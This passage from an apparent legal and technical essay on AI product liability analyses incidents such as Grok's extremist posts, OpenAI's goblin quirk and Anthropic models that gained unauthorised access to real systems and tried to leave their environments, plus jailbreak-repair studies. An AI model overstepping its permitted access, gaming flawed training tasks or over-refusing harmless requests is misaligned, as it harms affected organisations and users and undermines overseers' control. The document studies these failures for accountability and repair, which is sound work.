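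The warning also matters a great deal. A notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes does not warn anyone that it misjudges doses for people with kidney disease, so it should not count as adequate. Otherwise a developer could lower the legal standard it must meet by saying that its product is unreliable, which is roughly what Justice Tobriner wanted to avoid in *Barker*. The women in the Grok images were bystanders who had not agreed to any warning, and Ramakrishnan points out that the consumer expectations test works badly for people who never used the product. He suggests that courts could consider the clear safety expectations of third parties as well as users.

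### When nobody can see inside the model

Some scholars would avoid choosing between the categories. Nobody can read a model's weights and find the reason for a particular answer, and many writers conclude that injured people will ordinarily be unable to prove either carelessness or a defect. On this view, the law should make AI companies pay for the harm their products cause without proof of either, which would also give them a reason to find and fix problems that outsiders cannot see.

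In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which the American Law Institute posted in June, Geistfeld (2026) grants that strict liability may improve safety because of problems of proof, but he objects to its effect on insurance costs. The man with kidney disease probably has health insurance that covers his hospital bill. If the developer is strictly liable, its liability insurance covers the same bill, and users pay for that through higher prices. Such duplication already exists, but strict liability would extend it to far more injuries. Geistfeld argues that this would leave the people the rule is meant to protect worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the increase in their insurance costs.

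This is a strong reason not to assume that more liability always helps victims, but it depends on two amounts that are uncertain for AI. The duplication also shrinks when a health insurer can recover what it paid from the maker, as the insurers in *Boston Scientific* sought to do, though recovery costs money too. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are less concerned in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They note that existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did. That suggests developers will be able to buy cover, but it does not answer Geistfeld's point about paying for the same injury twice.

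In another article, *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey reply to the opacity argument more directly. They argue that courts rarely need to see inside the model, because they can apply existing tests, including the one for defective design, to outcomes without explaining how the AI reached them. Ramakrishnan compares the model to a human mind. A jury can find that a company supervised an employee badly without any neuroscience, and it can likewise consider a developer's policies, release decisions and overall accident record.

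Ramakrishnan takes one version of the problem more seriously. If the carelessness was too little testing, the man has to show that more testing would have prevented his injury, which is difficult when the model is opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often relaxed the rules of proof in such situations. For example, when a maker gives no warning, some courts presume that the injured person would have followed one.

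His own proposal is a compromise that fits single outputs fairly well. If a model does something clearly flawed, such as encouraging suicide, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, so payment would not be automatic. The injured person would therefore keep some reason to investigate what went wrong, and the findings would help anyone choosing a repair. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability weakens that incentive. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further and create a federal scheme, like workers' compensation, for certain kinds of AI. That could pay victims faster, but it would probably reveal less about causes.

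### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Product liability law mainly covers physical injury, so few people could have used it to sue over the posts, but the incident is a good test of the categories because xAI gave an unusually specific explanation.

An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 restored outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that the update caused Grok to "deviate from its intended behavior". One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, and another told it to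 reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI called the incident isolated and blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model.

If that explanation is complete, the failure is about as close as an assistant can come to a manufacturing defect. The weights hadn't changed, but for 16 hours xAI gave Grok faulty instructions. An investigator could find the fault by comparing the instructions Grok received with the ones xAI had approved.

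But xAI had also changed the instructions on purpose. Over the July 4 weekend, a few days before the update, it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The Decoder attributes similar wording to the outdated instructions, so published accounts differ on the source of the wording. If the deliberate line contributed to the posts, they resulted partly from a design choice, and a safer alternative was easy to find, since xAI soon deleted the line.

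The model is also harder to excuse than xAI suggested. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". An instruction to match the tone of a post is unwise on a network with extremist users, but a model with firmer training might have refused to go as far as praising Hitler. Grok's excessive compliance would have been present in every copy, before and after the update.

xAI could separate these causes by running the model on the same posts with the outdated instructions, with the deliberate line, with both and with neither, and then repeating the test on another company's model. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experiment, but its statement gave no figures. The result matters more for choosing a repair than for assigning blame. If the old code was the only cause, deleting it would be enough, but a model that imitates extremists on request needs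 further training.

### When deployment errors keep happening

The July posts were not the first time that an instruction had caused trouble for Grok, nor the last.

| 2025 | What happened | xAI's explanation | What xAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee made the change without asking | Removed the instruction |
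| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | Somebody modified the prompt without authorisation | Published its prompts, and promised reviews of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring |
| July 7–8 | Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler | An update restored outdated instructions | Removed the code, restructured the system and published a new prompt |
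| Mid-July | The new Grok 4 gave its surname as Hitler, and looked up Musk's views before giving opinions | The model searched the web for answers it did not have | Edited the prompt |

Each incident has its own explanation, and a lawyer could call the first three separate departures from what xAI intended. But a bottler whose line keeps producing cracked bottles has to examine the line as well as destroy the bottles. Product liability law has no obvious category for a flawed release process, because a process is not a product. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits testing, monitoring and release better, because jurors can then judge the company's conduct as a whole. Under negligence, the May incident would count heavily against xAI in a case over the July incident, since by then it knew that an instruction nobody had properly checked could reach the public.

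The number of errors is probably a poor guide to whether a process is defective. A company that releases updates every week will make more mistakes than one that releases them twice a year, and a single error may be enough to show a defect if the company had no check. A better test is whether the same step failed each time and the developer had reason to fix it. The answer depends on how one describes the step. If the problem in February and May was that employees edited the prompt without permission, July was something new, because the old instructions came in through a change to other code. But July was a repetition if the problem was that nobody tested the complete instructions before the public version of Grok received them.

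The broader description seems better. The reviews xAI promised in May covered changes to the prompt, but by xAI's account the July instructions arrived by another route. The May repair therefore looks like a point patch to the release process, and the July incident looks like a nearby failure that the patch didn't cover. The promised monitoring also did not prevent 16 hours of exposure.

A design fix would be to test the full set of instructions exactly as Grok receives them, including on hostile posts, and to release each change to a small share of users first. That would have had a good chance of catching the July update. It might not have caught the February instruction, which would have produced polite, well-written answers that left out certain sources. Someone with the authority to refuse that instruction would have had to read it. The politically incorrect line over the July 4 weekend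 is harder still to stop, because xAI wanted it there.

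## Telling an isolated error from a systemic flaw

Developers often learn of a harmful output from a single complaint. The kidney patient's conversation shows that the assistant can give a dangerous dose, but not how often it does, because people who get a safe dose have no reason to complain.

Five kinds of evidence can help the developer decide how far beyond that conversation to look.

| Evidence | How to check the dosing complaint | Result that suggests a wider flaw |
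|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Ask the man's exact question several hundred times | The dangerous dose comes back |
| Close variants | Change the wording, language, length or setting | Many of the variants fail too |
| Clustering | Sort known dangerous doses by product feature, user group and date | One group has far more than its share |
| Training cause | Look for examples or reward signals that favoured a confident single figure | Retraining without them lowers the failure rate |
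| Inheritance | Put the same questions to earlier and later versions | The failure persists from version to version |

### Repeating the same request

Repeating a request is the easiest check, but one or two repeats can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got inconsistent decisions, such as a refusal one time and a full answer another. A few of these differences came from the AI judge that sorted the answers. In the model Larsen studied most closely, 89% of requests about copyrighted text got inconsistent decisions, but none of the 15 about self-harm did.

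When Hambrick and colleagues asked each dosing question three times, OpenEvidence's answers matched in an average of 2.25 of the three possible pairs, ChatGPT's in 0.5 and Claude's in 0.25. But three repeats are too few to measure a failure that happens once in a hundred answers.

Suppose the developer asks the man's question 300 times, in fresh sessions, and never gets a dangerous dose. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

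(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The developer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to have less than a 5% chance of clearing a model that fails 1% of the time, which is close to the 300 given by the rule of three.

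The limit applies only to what the developer tested. Asking the man's question 300 times doesn't measure how often the assistant fails on other dosing questions. To get a limit for dosing questions in general, the developer needs to test 300 different ones, drawn at random from those users ask.

Even then, an upper limit of 1% is weak assurance for a product with a very large number of users.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials show no failure | Expected failures in a billion conversations | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out |
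|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10 million | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10,000 | 300,000 |

A test of 300 conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000, yet that failure would produce about 10,000 harmful answers in a billion conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. The invented dosing assistant receives only 10 million dosing questions a year, so at the same failure rate it would give 100 dangerous answers a year. If one in five led to a serious injury, there would be 20 injuries, as assumed earlier.

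The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this calculation to compare models, and finds that models with similar scores on a standard safety benchmark can fail at quite different rates when a tester repeats the prompts many times. Broadwater warns that the statistics treat every answer as independent. If a temporary fault in the service affects many answers at once, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

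The value of a clean result depends on how common the failure might be. Kaur considers 520 trials without a failure. If the tester is deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, that result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, and a single failure would shift the odds by more than that toward the higher rate. The developer heard about the man's conversation only because the answer was bad, so it can't count his complaint as one of these trials.

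### The same average with different repairs

A developer can't tell what to repair from an average failure rate, because two assistants can have the same average but very different probabilities of failure on individual queries. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each query, how often the model would produce the harmful behaviour if it answered that query many times.

Suppose Assistant A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a dangerous dose on every dosing question. Assistant B is safe on nearly all of them. But one question in 10,000 comes from someone who mentions kidney disease without saying how severe it is, and B gives one in ten of these people a dangerous dose. Its average is

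1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

Across a billion dosing questions, each assistant would give about 10,000 dangerous answers. If the developer repeats the man's question 300 times, A will probably give no dangerous answers and B about 30.

B needs a repair aimed at one group. The developer could make it ask about kidney function before giving these users a dose. This would affect only one dosing question in 10,000, so it would cause very little over-refusal. The same repair would do almost nothing for A, whose failures have no common feature. For A, the developer could generate a second answer and withhold the dose if the two disagree. If the answers are independent, both will be dangerous only once in ten billion questions. This check would work less well on B, which repeats a dangerous answer one time in ten.

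A's failures look isolated because none of them can be reproduced on request, but they harm as many people as B's. A developer that stops investigating when it can't reproduce a failure will miss flaws like A's.

Jones and colleagues also try to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. For many kinds of behaviour, these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them, so the team can extend the line to a much larger number of queries. They tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other behaviours. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries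 resemble what users will ask, which is hard to guarantee for a new product.

### Changing one detail

Testing close variants shows whether a failure depends on the exact request. *PatchBench* (2026) applies the same idea to repairs, testing whether a repair also works on similar harmful requests and leaves harmless ones unaffected. A failure may depend on a detail that no doctor would expect to matter. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. For one written case of a patient with suicidal thoughts, the product showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions that listed only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. A developer that tried only the versions without laboratory results would have concluded that the banner worked.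 Across 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in four.

Language can have a similar effect. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* includes a question about how much fluid should follow a dose of epinephrine. In English, ChatGPT answered correctly in all three runs and the Chinese model DeepSeek answered incorrectly in all three. In Chinese, DeepSeek was right every time and ChatGPT was wrong twice. Three runs are few, but a developer that tested in only one language would have missed its model's problem or exaggerated it.

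The test itself can also cause an apparent failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to sort cases by urgency, and in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. Their prompt made the product choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of one emergency, an asthma attack, and gave it to five general-purpose models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two other models improved almost as much.

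But when the same team used the original emergency cases, the effect reversed. Six models advised too little urgency in 17% of responses with the original prompt and in 50% when they answered patient-style messages freely. All the free answers counted as failures recommended same-day care, which the judges scored as less than an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not rule out a flaw in it. But the results give developers good reason to reproduce a failure in the form real users would encounter before retraining.

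### Looking for clusters

The emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test were asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes, with 32 responses each. The product gave too little urgency in 28 of the responses about asthma (88%) and 5 of those about diabetes (16%). It never made this error in another 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. The overall failure rate of 52% (33 of 64 responses) describes none of these conditions well. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the way the product judges emergencies needs a general repair, when asthma needs attention most.

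Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of its answers overall and 8% of those about high-risk cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22%. With only 50 high-risk cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall rates understate the danger to the patients most likely to come to harm.

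A developer can easily miss a cluster by sorting complaints by the wrong feature. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the product were responsible. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Retraining the model would have been wasted effort because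 its weights were not the cause.

The opposite mistake is to find a cluster that isn't there. If the developer groups dosing failures in 20 unrelated ways and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false cluster. It should test any promising pattern on new conversations before designing a repair around it.

### Searching training and comparing versions

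Tracing an error to training is strong evidence of a wider flaw, because training shapes answers to many requests at once. A few bad dosing answers in the training data may have had no effect. The evidence is stronger if a reward signal consistently scores answers that state a confident dose above answers that ask about kidney function. The best test is to retrain the model without that signal and count the failures again.

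Comparing an assistant with other models can help narrow down the cause of an error. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* had four AI tools check 60 children's prescriptions in two languages. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 93%, and all four were right in both languages on only 23 prescriptions. If only one company's assistant makes an error, the cause is more likely to be something that company did. If every assistant makes the error, it could come from text they all trained on or from the difficulty of the question.

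Later versions of an assistant often reuse training data, reward signals and even answers from their predecessors, so a failure that persists across versions suggests a shared cause. Comparing versions is difficult when the failure is rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 test runs per model typically produce no failures. By the rule of three, each model then fails less than 0.15% of the time, but one could still fail a hundred times as often as the other. The paper's method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's scores for possible next tokens. This makes the failure common enough to count, and the tester uses those counts to estimate how often it occurs without the reversal.

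### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes a quirk that did no serious harm but left unusually complete evidence. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Specific words are much easier to search for and count than dangerous doses, which an expert has to recognise, so OpenAI could trace this failure through several models and back to training.

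The company first looked into it in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1 and receiving complaints that the model was too familiar with users. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include them. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but the total did not seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, such mentions became much more common, and some users reported goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

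This time OpenAI found a cluster. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, and the ratio between the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

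On average, responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. But a third of the mentions appeared outside that personality, so its system prompt could not fully explain them.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had generated during reinforcement learning, setting those that mentioned goblins or gremlins against others for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This doesn't prove that the signal rewarded the words themselves, since playful answers may have scored well for other reasons and also happened to contain more goblins, but the signal was making goblins more likely in either case.

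The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins appeared elsewhere, OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. According to the company, the model learned the habit under one prompt and carried it over to others, and later training reinforced it. OpenAI had reused some of the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and many of the examples for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained goblins or gremlins. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

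The quirk carried over to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and never offered it with the new model, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. This is the best evidence that the flaw was no longer in the feature where it began. Anyone who had diagnosed the problem from the cluster alone would have removed the personality and expected the goblin mentions to stop.

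OpenAI made a design fix by removing the reward signal and filtering training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI therefore also added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo reports that the instruction appeared twice. OpenAI openly showed that this was a point patch by publishing a command that removes the instruction for users who want to "let the creatures run free".

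The patch was sensible, because retraining a model to remove a few mentions of goblins would have been disproportionate. The evidence for the design fix is less complete than the evidence for the diagnosis, since OpenAI's figures end with GPT-5.5, which began training too early to benefit from the fix. The word filter is also fairly narrow, and would not stop a different reward signal from spreading another habit in the same way. That habit might be worse, as when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

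### Intrusions during Anthropic's security tests

The goblins had one main cause, which OpenAI could remove. When Anthropic investigated a much more serious failure in 2026, it found at least two causes. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

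Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test setup. The models had written that they believed the systems were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

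Anthropic still thought that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents, but by September it also blamed two tendencies in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were reckless, pursuing a narrow task even when this could cause harm. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written about their beliefs.

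Much of the new evidence came from rerunning the incidents, sometimes with small changes. When Anthropic reran the newest model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in July had probably been luck. Anthropic also restarted Claude Mythos 5 from several points in its incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's actions changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. If it had made an honest mistake about its surroundings, weaker evidence should have been enough to correct it.

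Counting the incidents was also difficult. The company's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed a group that should have been included. In August the company found a fourth incident in that group. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as severe.

The failures were concentrated in one model but occurred in more than one kind of task. In a simulated security test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In simulated programming tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to leave its permitted environment in 59% of runs. Fixing the internet connection was necessary, but it would not have changed this behavior.

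Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it suspected flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only, or more easily, by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review in the spring had flagged over 10% of its training tasks for various problems. When researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, it attacked simulated outside systems in later tests. The model had misbehaved less before that training.

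Anthropic also regretted leaving out training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, the company resumed training from a midway point with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

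The misconfiguration resembles a manufacturing defect, while the recklessness resembles a design defect. The newer models still show some of that recklessness. In the simulated security test, they took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were not real. They were right, so the test can't show how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

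## Local patches and the failures next to them

OpenAI's goblin instruction was text that the model had to follow. Developers can also intervene inside a model without retraining all of it, by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, putting a short learned prefix in front of the input, or rewriting the weights behind a single fact. Each method is meant to stop a failure quickly without changing anything else.

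To check that promise, a developer has to test for both nearby failures and over-refusal. Many studies measure only the first.

### Steering a model's activations

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Activation steering* adds another list of numbers to these activations. The weights stay the same, and the developer can switch the repair off at any time.

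*PatchBench* compares four versions. The simplest, AST, takes three steps:

1. The developer takes 100 harmless prompts and adds endings to them, some that begin a refusal and some that begin to comply.
2. It runs the model on both kinds and records the activations at each layer. The main difference between them gives a direction, r, that goes with refusing.
3. When a user sends a request, the software adds that direction to the activations, h, in the middle half of the layers.

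h′ = h + αr

The developer has to choose the strength, α. The model still complies with harmful requests if α is too low, and it refuses harmless ones or produces incoherent text if α is too high. AST also applies the same strength to every request, including one for a recipe.

The other three methods try to steer the model only when necessary. CAST adds the same direction, but only when the activations look enough like those of known harmful requests. AlphaSteer calculates a separate addition for each request, using a matrix fitted to keep the addition close to zero for harmless ones. AdaSteer uses two directions, one towards refusal and one that counteracts it on harmless requests, and sets their strengths for each request. All three rely on harmful and harmless requests producing different activations, so they make mistakes where those activations overlap.

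### Four hundred failures and their neighbours

*PatchBench* starts from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The team gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, cut them by hand to 15,314, and put each one to eight open models, which always chose the most likely next token. WildGuard, a safety classifier, flagged 6,380 of the 122,512 answers (about 5%) as giving harmful help. An AI judge ranked each model's failures by comparing them in pairs. The team then read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 most serious, which left 400 confirmed failures, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks.

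For each failure tested, another model wrote 29 similar requests, or neighbours. Nineteen keep the harmful purpose: ten paraphrases, a French and a Spanish translation, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the form of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question, such as one about the treaty that bans a weapon.

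Each cell in the table gives two scores, and a good repair has a high number for both. The first is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses, counting the original and its 19 variants. The second is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse. The team tested four of the models on their own 50 failures.

| Model | No repair | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
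|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |

The refusal rates before any repair matter most for choosing between a point patch and a design fix. The models refused only 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts around each failure, so most of these failures were not isolated. A developer that blocked only the original wording would have left most of the variants unblocked.

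The figures probably exaggerate how far an ordinary failure extends, because the team chose its cases for severity. A model that gives a full and useful answer to a harmful request seems less likely to refuse when a comma changes than one that barely complies. The score also measures refusals rather than harm, so a vague answer to a misspelled request counts against the model even if it would help nobody.

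All four methods stopped many of the variants, but they differed widely in how many harmless prompts they made the model refuse. On Gemma 4B, AST raised the refusal of harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but the share of 500 harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 28.4%. With AdaSteer, the model refused slightly more of the harmful prompts and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones, so most of AST's over-refusal was avoidable. Lawyers could use such a comparison, since over-refusal counts as a drawback in the risk-utility test. But these harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, and AST would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

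Researchers often check for side effects by rerunning MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and conclude that a repair is harmless if the score doesn't drop. This check can miss all this. Under CAST, Llama 8B's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while its score on harmless neighbours fell by 26.3. AdaSteer hardly affected Mistral 7B's score on harmless neighbours but lowered its MMLU score by 11.85 points, so neither test can replace the other.

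The models also refused harmless prompts for different reasons. Llama 8B with AlphaSteer mostly refused those that shared the form of the harmful request, while Gemma 4B with CAST more often refused those that shared the request's words. A developer who checked only for alarming words would have missed Llama's problem.

The measurements look fairly sound. WildGuard's labels matched the majority label from three human readers on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed refusals more often than it flagged false ones, so real over-refusal may be slightly higher than measured. When GPT-4o wrote the neighbours instead, the averages changed by a few points and the ranking of the methods on harmful prompts stayed the same.

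The methods ranked differently on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion weights. AST, the bluntest method on the small models, refused only 5.5% of harmless prompts but stopped only 62.5% of harmful ones. AlphaSteer stopped the largest share of harmful prompts (79.7%) but also refused the largest share of harmless ones. A developer can't assume that a method will perform similarly on different models.

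These patches are less local than the name suggests. The team fitted CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer on about 1,500 harmful prompts per model, then tuned them on a separate set that included the same kinds of neighbours. The results therefore show how well general steering towards refusal works on new failures, not what a developer could do with one complaint. Refusal is also the only remedy these methods offer. The man with kidney disease needed the assistant to ask about his kidneys, and steering it towards refusal would at best have made it refer him to a pharmacist.

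### A learned prefix

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from an even smaller change. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The patch is 50 extra embeddings placed before those of the user's input. It acts like a system prompt, but its embeddings are learned in training and need not correspond to any words.

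To make a patch, the developer needs a second model that already behaves more safely. In the first stage, the safer model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the 50 embeddings until the faulty model tends to give the same answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and a worse one from the faulty model, and trains the embeddings to make the safe one relatively more likely. The faulty model's weights never change. A patch for Llama-2-7B took under two hours to train on 1,079 examples. The patch is 4.71 megabytes and the model is about 13 gigabytes, so a company could send the patch to customers almost instantly.

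The team tried patches on three problems. For toxic language, they generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. The patch cut that share from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B. On a second collection of prompts that the team had not used in training, Llama-2's share fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. For gender bias, a patch nearly eliminated gendered words from descriptions of people whose gender the prompt had not given.

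The third problem was closest to the one in *PatchBench*. Three models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of 320 harmful requests before the patch and to none after it. Adding a sentence that asked for safe responses instead lowered the rate only to between 28% and 57%. The patched models also withstood three automated jailbreaking methods that had succeeded every time against the unpatched ones.

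The two studies tested different kinds of models, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a small patch can be both broad and clean. *PatchBench* used models as their developers had released them, which failed on about one prompt in twenty, and examined their behaviour close to those failures. Arif and colleagues made their own vulnerable models by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions until they complied with most harmful requests. A model that hardly ever refuses needs a broad push towards refusal, but the same push could do more damage to a model that already refuses correctly most of the time.

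The larger gap is that Arif and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests the patched models refused. A model that refused everything would also score zero on their harmful requests. Some of their results suggest a problem of this kind. For all three models, the patched version's perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, matches the safer model's to four decimal places. Two models answering 320 requests in their own words would be unlikely to match so closely, so both were probably giving the same stock refusal. In the bias test, a patched model was given one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. It continued both with the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travel, which contains no gendered words but has nothing to do with either prompt.

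After the toxicity patches, the two Llama models lost less than a point on MMLU, while a third model, Aya-23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. As the CAST results showed, a steady MMLU score does little to rule out over-refusal. The transfer to a second set of toxic prompts is good evidence that a prefix can reduce nearby failures, but the prefix's effect on harmless requests remains unknown.

Training a prefix to fix a new problem can also weaken its earlier repairs, which matters to any developer that receives complaints one after another. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, a toxicity patch reduced the rate of toxic prompts from 100% to 43%. Training the same prefix further to reduce gender bias raised the rate to 58%, even though half the new training examples came from the toxicity problem. After a third round, on harmful requests, the rate reached 85%. Keeping the patches separate and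 using them together gave a rate of 93%, and averaging them gave 99%.

A developer that ships a patch for each complaint may reopen old failures without noticing. To catch these, it would have to keep a record of every earlier failure and similar cases, and retest them all before each release.

### Editing one fact

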